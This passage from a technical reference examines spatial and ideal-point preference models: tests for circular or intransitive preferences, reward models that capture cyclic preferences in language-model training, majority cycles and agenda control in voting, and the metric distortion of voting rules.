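Defenders of the model can accept most of this and reply that the model only has to be useful. Junge and Koenig (2007), who study decision-making in the European Union, call spatial models "useful analytical tools" for describing collective choices. Many of those uses don't require people to judge policies by distance. Humphreys and Laver distinguish strongly spatial models, in which people do judge by distance, from weakly spatial ones, in which policies have positions but preferences over them can have almost any shape.

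There is also a mathematical reason to expect distance to work near an ideal point. A smooth utility function is flat at its peak, so losses close to the peak are approximately quadratic. In the budget example, if we change both amounts by 0.1 instead of 1, utility falls by 0.122 when both rise, 0.118 when both fall, and 0.040 when one rises and the other falls. The asymmetry between raising and cutting both amounts has almost disappeared, but the interaction between them is just as strong. The argument therefore justifies elliptical indifference curves, but circular ones only if the same change of axes works for everyone. It also gives little reason to expect distance to work for voters choosing between two candidates who are both far from their ideal.

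To test circles against personal ellipses fairly, we could compare a plane with personal weights to an ordinary three-dimensional model, since both use three numbers per person. We would fit each model to some of each person's comparisons and see which better predicts the rest. If the weighted plane does better, people differ in how much they care about the same issues, but if the three-dimensional model does better, the plane was probably missing an issue.

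We can also test for circles without fitting a model. *Spherical Preferences* (2020) proves that continuous preferences have circular or spherical indifference curves, or straight ones as a limiting case, exactly when they satisfy one condition. If a person prefers one small change to another, they must still prefer it after we shift both by the same amount in a direction at right angles to them. Dan's preferences fail this test. He is indifferent between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a loss of 10 for each, but if we shift both by (1, −1), they become (2, 0) and (0, −2), and his losses are 4 and 36. Carol is indifferent both before and after the shift. The test requires agreed units for each issue, because the units determine which changes are at right angles.

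### How many points can share a nearest neighbour?

In *Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces* (1986), Amos Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson found another test that needs no fitted positions. In a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, ties aside. Suppose z is the nearest neighbour of both a and b. Then a and b are farther from each other than either is from z, so ab is the longest side of the triangle and the angle at z is more than 60 degrees. Six such angles would add up to more than a full circle. On a line the limit is two, and in three dimensions it is 12.

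Tversky observed in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that most research on similarity assumed that points in a space could represent objects adequately. When he and Hutchinson later examined 100 sets of similarity data, most of the perceptual sets, such as judgements of colours and sounds, were consistent with points drawn from a low-dimensional space, but many sets about concepts were not. The sets that fit worst included a general term along with its examples. For example, people judged nearly every fruit to be more similar to "fruit" than to any other fruit.

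Tversky, Rinott and Newman turn the idea into a statistic in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*. For each point, they count how many others have it as their nearest neighbour, then average the squares of these counts. If 20 fruits all have "fruit" as their nearest neighbour, the average for the 21 items is 401/21, or about 19. In a plane the average cannot exceed 5, because no count exceeds 5 and the counts average 1.

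These limits apply when each item's favourite is another item in the same set, as when a shop recommends the most similar product. Thorburn and colleagues suggest treating each word in an embedding as having a "preference" for words with similar meanings. Representing a word such as "fruit" can then require many dimensions, even if it is the only word close to so many others. The limits do not apply to voters choosing among candidates. A million voters can all be closest to the same candidate, because their ideal points can be as close together as we like.

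## What happens when a person's choices run in a circle?

As the first section showed, no ideal point can represent someone who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The other models so far can't either, because they also give every alternative a number for each person, such as a weighted distance or a distance adjusted for quality. The number for a would have to be better than itself, however many dimensions the model has. The theorem that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough for any profile doesn't apply, because it assumes that each person has a ranking.

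Wherever we place the points, the model gets at least one comparison wrong in every circle. Circles that share no pair each add at least one error, but a single error can account for many circles that share a pair. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of someone who always prefers the higher of two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except that they prefer 0 to 101. This person has 100 circles of three, one for each number in between. Yet a ranking from 101 down to 0 gets only one of the 5,151 pairs wrong, so the number of circles is a poor measure of the error.

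### Log-odds around a circle

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around a circle of three or more options add up to zero. The same is true of ideal-point models that use minus the squared distance as the score. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 2/3. The odds at each step are two to one, so the log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair, as it did for the pooled judgements in the first section. If all pairs come up equally often, the maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each alternative's average share of wins. Here each alternative wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third against the other, which averages one half, so the fit gives them all equal scores. It would give the same scores for someone who chose by tossing a coin.

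Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options will also choose in a circle a quarter of the time. Experimenters therefore have to ask the same questions many times to find out whether people have intransitive preferences.

### Tversky's gambles

A simple rule can make choices circular. Suppose that someone compares three flats, which have these scores (higher is better):

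| Flat | Rent | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If this person always picks the flat that is better on more attributes, they choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. The three attributes correspond to the three voters in a majority cycle.

The mathematician Kenneth May tried something similar in 1954. He asked students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and some of them chose in a circle. But each student compared each pair only once, so some of the circles could have been mistakes. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) lists May's study among seven that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must also choose x over z at least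 half the time.

Tversky designed five gambles to produce violations:

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff. But he expected them to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose the gamble with the better chance of winning. He invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices followed this pattern. Over five weeks, each student compared every pair 20 times.

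The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. The log-odds around this circle add up to 7.7 instead of zero. The participant's ten majority preferences can be divided into three circles that share no pair (a, b, d; b, c, e; and a, c, d, e), so every ranking gets at least three of the ten pairs wrong. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts choice probabilities between 44% and 56% for every pair. These error figures are this reference's own calculations.

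Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he found the violation statistically significant for five of them. When he explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the circular pattern with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps in probability. He also found circles in choices between college applicants. Among 15 students selected in a similar way, 31% of triples of applicants were circular, compared with the 20% he would expect if preferences were transitive but noisy.

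Tversky suggested that choices may run in a circle because of how people compare alternatives. In a distance model, a person evaluates each alternative separately and then compares the totals. But people may compare two alternatives one attribute at a time, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the results. Tversky proved that when there are three or more attributes, this second method guarantees transitive preferences only if the effect of each difference is proportional to its size. Squared distance meets this condition if we measure each attribute by its squared deviation from the ideal.

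The flats show what happens when the condition fails. Each has a total score of 6, so someone who adds up the differences is indifferent between them. Someone who counts the attributes on which each flat is better prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Someone who cubes each difference, which gives large differences extra weight, has the reverse of each of these preferences.

### One ranking or several?

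Regenwetter and his co-authors argue that choices like those of Tversky's participants may come from consistent preferences that change over time. In their example, a student regularly offers his adviser a choice of two of three meeting places, a, b and c, and she picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching. On Mondays she teaches next to a, on Wednesdays next to b, and on Fridays next to c. Over 90 meetings, she chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time, although her ranking is consistent on any given day.

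Their model assumes that a person has some ranking whenever they answer a question, but that the ranking may change from one question to the next. No ranking can agree with all three steps of a circle, so

$$P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) + P(c \text{ over } a) \le 2.$$

Changing rankings can therefore produce at most two thirds at each step. For a circle of five, the sum is at most 4, or 80% at each step.

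Tversky's first participant had a sum of 4.10, only just over this limit. A person who used the five rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd equally often would give similar answers. That person would choose in the direction of the circle 80% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for the participant, depending on the pair. For the other five pairs, the person's majority choice would win 60% of the time, compared with 55% to 70% for the participant. This comparison was calculated for this report. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the choices of all eight participants and found only one whose choices differed significantly from what changing rankings allow.

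They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Only two of the 54 sets of answers were significantly inconsistent with changing rankings, and both came from the same student. At a 5% significance level, we would expect two or three such results by chance.

But these tests can't show that anyone's preferences were transitive, as Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out. Suppose that two people compare a, b and c in each of 100 rounds:

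| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with ranking abc | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with ranking bca | 34 | 0 |
| Rounds with ranking cab | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 66 |
| Rounds with b over a, c over b, a over c | 0 | 34 |
| Share choosing a over b | 66% | 66% |
| Share choosing b over c | 67% | 66% |
| Share choosing c over a | 67% | 66% |

Person 1 is consistent in every round, and person 2 chooses in a circle in every round. Their overall shares are almost the same, and both satisfy the inequality above. We can tell them apart only if we know which answers came from the same round, and Tversky's surviving data do not record this. Birnbaum nevertheless agrees that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming". *Risky decision making* (2016) also concludes that the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity was not decisive.

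Other researchers find stronger signs of intransitive preferences. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a version of Tversky's attribute-by-attribute model to data from six replications of his gambling task. The model fitted most people well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. But such violations can also occur when a person's ranking of the options changes.

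In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used a paradox about chance to design lotteries for which circles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered noisy but transitive preferences as an explanation. Suppose lottery a pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, b pays 1, 6 or 8, and c pays 3, 5 or 7. Each pays 5 on average, but a pays more than b with probability 5/9, b pays more than c with probability 5/9, and c pays more than a with probability 5/9. Someone who prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle.

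Tversky chose his alternatives to provoke circles, and so did Butler and Pogrebna. Their results are evidence that circles can occur, but they don't measure how often people's everyday preferences are circular.

### An ideal point that moves

An ideal-point model can represent the adviser exactly if her ideal point moves from day to day. If we know it is Wednesday, we can also predict that she will choose b whenever the student offers it.

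If we don't know the day, a model in which a person's ranking changes from day to day predicts much less. Suppose someone chooses a over b 90% of the time and b over c 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model predicts that they choose a over c 98.8% of the time, but changing rankings imply only that they do so at least 80% of the time. If they make each of the first two choices two thirds of the time instead, Bradley–Terry predicts 80%, and changing rankings allow anything from 33% to 100%.

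The model predicts nothing if the ideal point can also depend on which two alternatives are offered. For each pair, we could put the ideal point next to whichever alternative the person chose. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so 45 ideal points would reproduce any set of answers.

A moving ideal point is easier to test if the alternatives lie on a line, because then it can't produce a circle of majority choices. Each occasion is like a voter with a position on the line, and the majority agrees with the median one.

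Tversky's gambles lie on a line if the axes are payoff and probability. Each gamble pays 25 cents less than the one before and has a 1/24 higher chance of winning, so the five are evenly spaced. To prefer a to b, a person's ideal point must be on a's side of the midpoint between a and b. To prefer e to a, it must be on e's side of the midpoint between a and e. It can't be in both places at once, so the percentages for how often a person chooses a over b and e over a can add up to at most 100%. For Tversky's first participant, they add up to 160%.

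Changing rankings may explain this participant's choices, but a moving ideal point in the space of payoffs and probabilities can't. Weighting the two attributes differently wouldn't help, because the gambles would still be evenly spaced along a line. This argument is original to this report, and it assumes that equal steps in payoff always count equally, as do equal steps in probability.

### Giving numbers to pairs

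A model that represents circles directly has to give a number to each pair of alternatives instead of to each alternative. This number, φ(x, y), is positive if the person prefers x to y, and φ is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The mathematician Peter Fishburn developed a theory of utility from such functions in the 1980s. To compare two gambles, his theory averages φ over all pairs of outcomes, weighting each pair by its probability. Ordinary utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), which rules out circles.

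With a separate number for every pair, 1,000 alternatives would need 499,500 numbers, and the answer to one question would tell us nothing about the others. In 2016 the computer scientists Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published a more economical model called blade-chest. It gives each alternative two positions, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. One version sets the log-odds of a beating b to

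$$\|\text{blade}_b - \text{chest}_a\|^2 - \|\text{blade}_a - \text{chest}_b\|^2.$$

Alternative *a* is likely to beat *b* if *a*'s blade is closer to *b*'s chest than *b*'s blade is to *a*'s chest. The model still uses Euclidean distances, but measures them between alternatives instead of from an ideal point.

The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, applies the same idea to responses from language models. With two coordinates per response, the log-odds of i beating j are

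$$s(i,j) = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

If both vectors have length 1, this is the sine of the angle from i anticlockwise to j. Take three vectors 120 degrees apart: a at (1, 0), b at (−0.5, 0.866) and c at (−0.5, −0.866). The score of a against b is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The scores of b against c and of c against a are also 0.866. Each response therefore beats the next with probability

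$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.866}} \approx 0.70.$$

The full model also multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 0.80 would lower the probability to two thirds.

If we place every response at (r, 1), where r is its score, then s(i, j) is $r_i - r_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. All the vectors then end on a line to one side of the origin, so they can't surround it, as they would have to do to form a circle of preferences.

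With more coordinates, the model calculates this score for each pair of coordinates and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates per response are enough to reproduce any set of scores among k responses. A model with that many coordinates can fit anything, so the model can make useful predictions only if it has far fewer.

Zhang and his co-authors first tested the General Preference Model on artificial circles of preference. They built these from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that an AI model had rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. No model that gives each response a single score could have exceeded 67%, because any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs in a circle wrong.

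The results on ordinary preference data are less clear. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the General Preference Model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Zhang and his co-authors then used each kind of reward model to train a chatbot, and an AI judge compared the chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. The General Preference Model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but also to longer answers every time. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in ten of the 12.

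### Separating the circular part

Most preferences that run in a circle also contain some overall order, and we can separate the two. Suppose that a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 80% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time. The log-odds are 1.10, 1.39 and 0.41, which add up to 2.89. If we subtract a third of this, 0.96, from each, we are left with 0.14, 0.42 and −0.56. These add up to zero, so we can write them as differences between ordinary scores, for example 0.56 for a, 0.42 for b and 0 for c. The circular part is the 0.96 that we subtracted from each.

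Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, put both parts into one model. Each response has an ordinary score and a vector, and the log-odds are

$$r_i - r_j + s(i,j).$$

They added the ordinary score because the General Preference Model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a circle. With two coordinates, it never can. One vector beats another if the second is less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so all the vectors it beats must lie within half a turn. Three vectors that form a circle don't, because they surround the origin. More coordinates help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some circle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member. An ordinary score solves the problem because it can be as high as necessary.

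Their experiments with artificial data agreed with this. Each prompt had three responses whose preferences ran in a circle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, as the models learned which response was best. At that stage, they got the three pairs with the best response right and did no better than chance on the other three. The combined model then learned the circle too, but the General Preference Model with two coordinates did not.

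On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the test, the gains were small. The combined model scored 57.6% with a small language model and 71.0% with a larger one, beating the best alternative by 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points. With the larger model, removing a constraint on the length of the vectors changed the average by up to a percentage point, so an improvement of 0.85 is not strong evidence. Huang and his co-authors also emphasise the combined model's score on questions with several equally good answers, which was 74.51% against 73.53%. All the figures in this category are multiples of 1/102, so this difference appears to be a single question.

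The two parts were not cleanly separated either. If the vectors don't average zero, the part meant for circles can also contain some of the overall order. Huang and his co-authors found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model.

Even if a model represents circular preferences, they may have little effect on training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) generates several responses to each prompt and uses the General Preference Model to calculate each response's average score against the others. If the group has one response from each position in our 120-degree example, each response scores 0.866 against one rival and −0.866 against the other, so every average is zero and the circle has no effect on training. It has an effect only if the group has more responses from some positions than from others.

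A chatbot that Umer and colleagues trained in this way had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% when they used a Bradley–Terry reward. But their method also keeps the aspects of quality on the same scale and intervenes when training concentrates on one of them. Either feature could explain the improvement, so the higher win rate isn't evidence that people's preferences are circular.

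### Choosing when nothing is best

When preferences run in a circle, no alternative is best. If a chatbot always gives response a, and people prefer c to a 70% of the time, the chatbot would do better with c. But it would then do better to switch from c to b, and from b back to a.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, replaces the best response with an equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang (2026) describe the method in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. Developers first train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, without giving each response a score. They then treat the choice of response as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, which sets the probability of giving each response, and wants people to prefer its responses to the other player's. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps both players close to a reference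 model, the aim is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy. In the 120-degree example, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time and wins half the time against any opponent.

If the circle is uneven, a response with a low ordinary score can still appear often in equilibrium. In the earlier example, a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 80%, and c beats a 60%. The margins over one half are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.10. In equilibrium, the probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the policy's probabilities are 46% for a, 15% for b and 38% for c. Although c has the lowest ordinary score, it appears more than twice as often as b because it is the only response that beats a.

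Developers usually approach the equilibrium through self-play, which makes a response more likely if it beats the policy's current mixture of responses. When preferences are circular, the policy can keep cycling. If it gives a too often, c becomes more successful, and then b. Huang and his co-authors prove that in their version of self-play, the average of all the policies during training converges to an equilibrium, but their proof doesn't cover the final policy.

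Koriyama and Liang object that the equilibrium is pessimistic, because it is chosen to do well against the opponent most likely to beat it. This matters even when nobody's preferences are circular. Suppose that response a beats each of eight ordinary responses 90% of the time but loses to c 51% of the time, and that c beats each of the eight only 51% of the time. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives c, because no other response beats it more than half the time. A reward based on the average win rate would favour a, which averages 85%, compared with 51% for c.

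An alternative to Nash learning repeatedly replaces the current response with a random new one, giving higher probability to responses that people prefer to the current one. When the circular part of people's preferences is small, the two methods provably give nearly the same result, and both remain close to ordinary reward-based training. In both methods, the first step is approximately the same as training on each response's average score against the reference model's responses. The circular part first makes a difference in the second step, and further steps add little. So how much developers would gain from either method depends on how circular the preferences in their data are. Some of those circles may come from pooling the answers of people who each have a consistent ranking.

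## What does the error do to voting and other collective choices?

An ideal-point model that gets only a few comparisons wrong can still predict the wrong winner of a vote. But group decisions can be unstable even when the model describes every voter exactly. On a line, the median voter's favourite beats every other alternative. In two or more dimensions, usually every policy can be beaten by another, even if voters can choose any point in the space.

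If more than half of the voters have ideal points strictly on one side of a straight line through the current policy, a small step towards that side, at right angles to the line, brings the policy closer to all of their ideal points. A policy is therefore unbeatable only if no line through it has a majority strictly on one side.

Suppose five voters are at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). No line through (0, 0) has three of them on one side, so (0, 0) is unbeatable. If the voter at (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.1), that voter and the two at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) form a majority that prefers (−0.0025, 0.05) to (0, 0).

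The economist Charles Plott proved in 1967 that an unbeatable policy needs this kind of balance. If the number of voters is odd and one of them is at the policy, the others must form pairs in exactly opposite directions from it. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended the theorem to a continuous spread of voters, where the share of voters in any cone of directions from the policy must equal the share in the opposite cone.

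### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

Without an unbeatable policy, whoever decides the order of votes has a lot of power. Take the three people from the first section, at (2, 1), (5, 3) and (1, 4), and start with a policy in the middle:

| Policy | Distance to person 1 | Distance to person 2 | Distance to person 3 | Who prefers it to the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.24 | |
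| (4, 1.5) | 2.06 | 1.80 | 3.91 | 1 and 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 5.15 | 3.54 | 1 and 3 |
| (2, 7) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.16 | 2 and 3 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, but all three people prefer the first policy to the last.

The agenda setter can continue in this way indefinitely. A policy and its mirror image in the line through persons 1 and 2 are equally far from both of them, so both will accept a proposal just short of the mirror image. The same is true of the other two pairs. Reflecting a policy in the three sides of the triangle in turn flips it and moves it a fixed distance (about 5.1 units for this triangle). By repeating these three steps, the agenda setter can move the policy so far away that all three people prefer any given target to it, and then propose that target.

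McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved the result for any number of voters with Euclidean preferences, provided that every policy can be beaten. Norman Schofield published a version for differentiable utility functions in 1978, though Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of the proofs. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, then showed that majority cycles generally connect almost all policies in the space. This version requires only that preferences be continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. McKelvey found that agendas can even reach policies that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the example.

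*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) notes that the agenda setter must be free to add suitable intermediate policies. In three or more dimensions, an agenda setter may not have to accept temporary losses. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that, unless the ideal points are specially aligned, any policy other than the agenda setter's own ideal is "improvable", meaning that the agenda setter and a majority both prefer some other policy.

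### Why outcomes tend to stay near the centre

Fiorina and Shepsle's *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1980) reports that some authors took these theorems to rule out a science of politics, while others were less worried. One reason for optimism is that the agenda above works only if nobody else makes proposals and no voter looks ahead. After the last vote, anyone could propose (3, 3) again and win unanimously.

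Another reason is that policy is much harder to move outwards than inwards. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has at most half the voters strictly on either side. If all median lines met at one point, that point would be unbeatable and the yolk would have a radius of zero. For three voters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle. In the example, its centre is near (2.5, 2.6) and its radius is about 1.

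A proposal can beat the current policy only if it is at most two yolk radii farther from the yolk's centre. In the table, that limit was 2.0 units, and the three votes moved the policy outwards by 1.2, 1.1 and 1.5 units. When thousands of voters are spread fairly evenly around a centre, every median line passes close to it, so the yolk is small. If its radius were 0.05, moving a policy from the centre to a point 4 units away would take at least 40 votes. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area.

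Voters who look ahead restrict the agenda setter further. One policy "covers" another if it beats both that policy and everything that policy beats. In the example, (3, 3) covers (2, 7), because anyone who prefers (2, 7) to a third policy must also prefer (3, 3) to it. In 1980 the political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced the uncovered set, the set of policies that no other policy covers. He showed that under a common type of agenda, voters who look ahead choose an uncovered policy. In 1986 McKelvey proved that every uncovered policy is within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre.

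### How often majorities cycle

Cycles are rare in large elections, as Elkind and colleagues note. Adrian Van Deemen's review of 37 studies counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but researchers are probably more likely to report an election with a cycle than one without. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found cycles in only 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests extracted from the ballots of 84 elections. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune found a cycle in only one of 189 ranked-ballot elections held in the United States between 2004 and 2022.

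Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300.

Ideal-point models predict this pattern. If voters rank three candidates at random, the probability of a cycle rises with the size of the electorate, to about 8.8%. In Tideman and Plassmann's spatial model, the probability falls from 5% with 100 voters to 0.06% with 10,000. This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, because his agenda setter can propose a new policy for every vote, while an election has a short list of candidates.

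Legislatures are closer to the theorem's assumptions, since members can propose amendments. The political scientist William Riker reconstructed a majority cycle behind the US House of Representatives' 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in territory acquired from Mexico.

The cycles that do occur in large elections often depend on narrow majorities. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, majorities preferred Manigo to Hutchinson, Hutchinson to Resnick, and Resnick to Manigo. The first majority was 11,370 to 11,322. If a model got this comparison wrong for 25 of the voters who preferred Manigo, about 0.1% of all voters in the comparison, it would reverse the majority and the cycle would disappear.

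### One wrong comparison can decide the winner

Fitting voters on a line always removes a cycle, because voters on a line have a median. The smallest example is the circular profile abc, bca, cab, which fits in a plane but not on a line. We can make it fit on a line by changing just one of its nine comparisons, and there are three ways to do so:

| Change | Alternative in the middle of the line | Majority winner after the change |
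|---|---|---|
| cab becomes cba | b | b |
| abc becomes acb | c | c |
| bca becomes bac | a | a |

All three fits are equally good, and each makes a different alternative the winner. The voters' rankings are symmetric in a, b and c, so they are no basis for preferring one winner. A program that reports only its best fit would still show a clear winner, which might depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which it tried the three lines.

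A poor fit can also change the result when there is no cycle. Suppose 100 voters have these rankings:

| Voters | True ranking | Ranking on the best line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | abc | abc |
| 25 | bca | bca |
| 20 | bac | bac |
| 15 | cab | cba |

Alternative a is the Condorcet winner, since it beats b by 55 to 45 and c by 60 to 40. On a line, one alternative must be in the middle, and the model gets one comparison wrong for every voter who ranks that alternative last. The fewest voters rank b last, so the best line puts b in the middle. This line gets 285 of the 300 comparisons right, or 95%, but on it b beats a by 60 to 40.

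Random mistakes would do much less damage. If each voter's answer about a and b had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a would still win by about 54.5 to 45.5 on average. But the line's 15 mistakes all concern this pair and all favour b. The model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will find the right winner, and we need the error rate for each pair of leading alternatives. A 55% majority is safe only if the model is wrong about that pair for fewer than 5% of voters. We calculated the 100-voter example and the error limits for this reference.

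### How much distance a ranking can hide

Naming the wrong majority winner may not matter much if voters are almost indifferent between the candidates. Metric distortion, introduced in the first section, measures how large the loss can be if each voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate really is the distance between them and the voting rule uses only the voters' rankings.

In the two-voter example from that section, one voter is at the same position as their favourite candidate and the other is midway between the two candidates. A rule that always elects the same candidate from the same ballots can therefore elect a candidate whose total distance from the voters is three times the minimum.

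A Condorcet winner is never worse than this. Let w be the winner, b any other candidate, and D the distance between them, and suppose that a share p of the n voters prefers w to b. Each of these voters must be at least D/2 from b, so the total distance to b is at least pnD/2. Every other voter is at most D farther from w than from b. The total distance to w is therefore at most

$$1+\frac{2(1-p)}{p}=\frac{2}{p}-1$$

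times the total distance to b. With p at least one half, this ratio is at most 3.

We can use the same formula to calculate how much harm a modelling error might do. Suppose an election based on fitted rankings has a Condorcet winner, but the model may be wrong about any given pair of candidates for up to 10% of voters. At least 40% of voters must still truly prefer the winner to any given rival, so the limit rises from 3 to 4. If the model may be wrong about a pair for up to 20% of voters, the limit is about 5.7. This extension to fitted rankings is original to this reference.

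These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be small. With the positions from the first section, the distances from the three people in the cycle add up to 12.2 for a, 13.7 for b and 11.5 for c. If a fit on a line made b the winner, the total would be 19% above the minimum.

### Which voting rules come close to the limit

Plurality, the rule used in many national elections, does far worse. It elects the candidate with the most first choices. Suppose nine of ten candidates are at the same point, along with 900 voters who divide their first choices equally among them. The tenth candidate is 2 units away, and the other 100 voters are midway and rank that candidate first. All ten candidates have 100 first choices, so one more vote could elect the tenth. That candidate's total distance from the voters is 1,900, which is 19 times the total of 100 for each of the others. With m candidates, plurality's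 worst-case ratio is 2m − 1.

*Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) shows that the distortion of the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, depends on the number of dimensions. With m candidates, the distortion can grow roughly like the square root of log m in general, but at most like log log m if the number of dimensions is small and fixed. Having few dimensions doesn't improve plurality's worst case, which already occurs on a line.

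The Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise votes, has a distortion of 5. In 2019, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule with a distortion of about 4.24. A year later, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found one with a distortion of 3, the lowest possible for a rule that doesn't use chance.

Their rule elects a candidate a for whom we can match each voter i with a voter M(i), so that no two voters share a match and each i likes a at least as much as M(i)'s favourite. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that every election has such a candidate. In the three-person cycle, a qualifies because we can match person 1 with person 3, person 2 with person 1, and person 3 with person 2. Candidates b and c also qualify, by symmetry.

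The proof that this candidate's distortion is at most 3 is short. Write t(i) for voter i's favourite and let b be any other candidate. Because i likes a at least as much as t(M(i)),

$$d(i,a)\le d(i,t(M(i)))\le d(i,b)+d(b,t(M(i))).$$

When we add this up over all voters, the last term includes each voter's favourite exactly once. The distance from b to t(i) is at most d(i, b) + d(i, t(i)), which is at most 2d(i, b). So the total distance to a is at most 1 + 2 = 3 times the total distance to b.

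A simpler rule, Plurality Veto, now gives the same guarantee. Each candidate starts with one point for each first choice, and the voters take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has any. The last candidate with points wins. In the three-person cycle, b wins if the voters go in the order 1, 2, 3, but c wins if the order is 2, 3, 1. As with the line, something other than preferences breaks the tie, in this case the voting order. But Plurality Veto uses the true rankings, so the limit of 3 applies whichever candidate wins.

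### What lotteries and richer ballots add

A rule that uses chance can do better on average. In the two-voter example, the total distances to the candidates are 0.5 and 1.5, so a coin toss between them gives an expected total of 1, twice the minimum. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) notes that no lottery can guarantee less than twice the minimum, even on a line. More complicated elections raise this lower bound to 2.1126, disproving an earlier conjecture that 2 was achievable in general.

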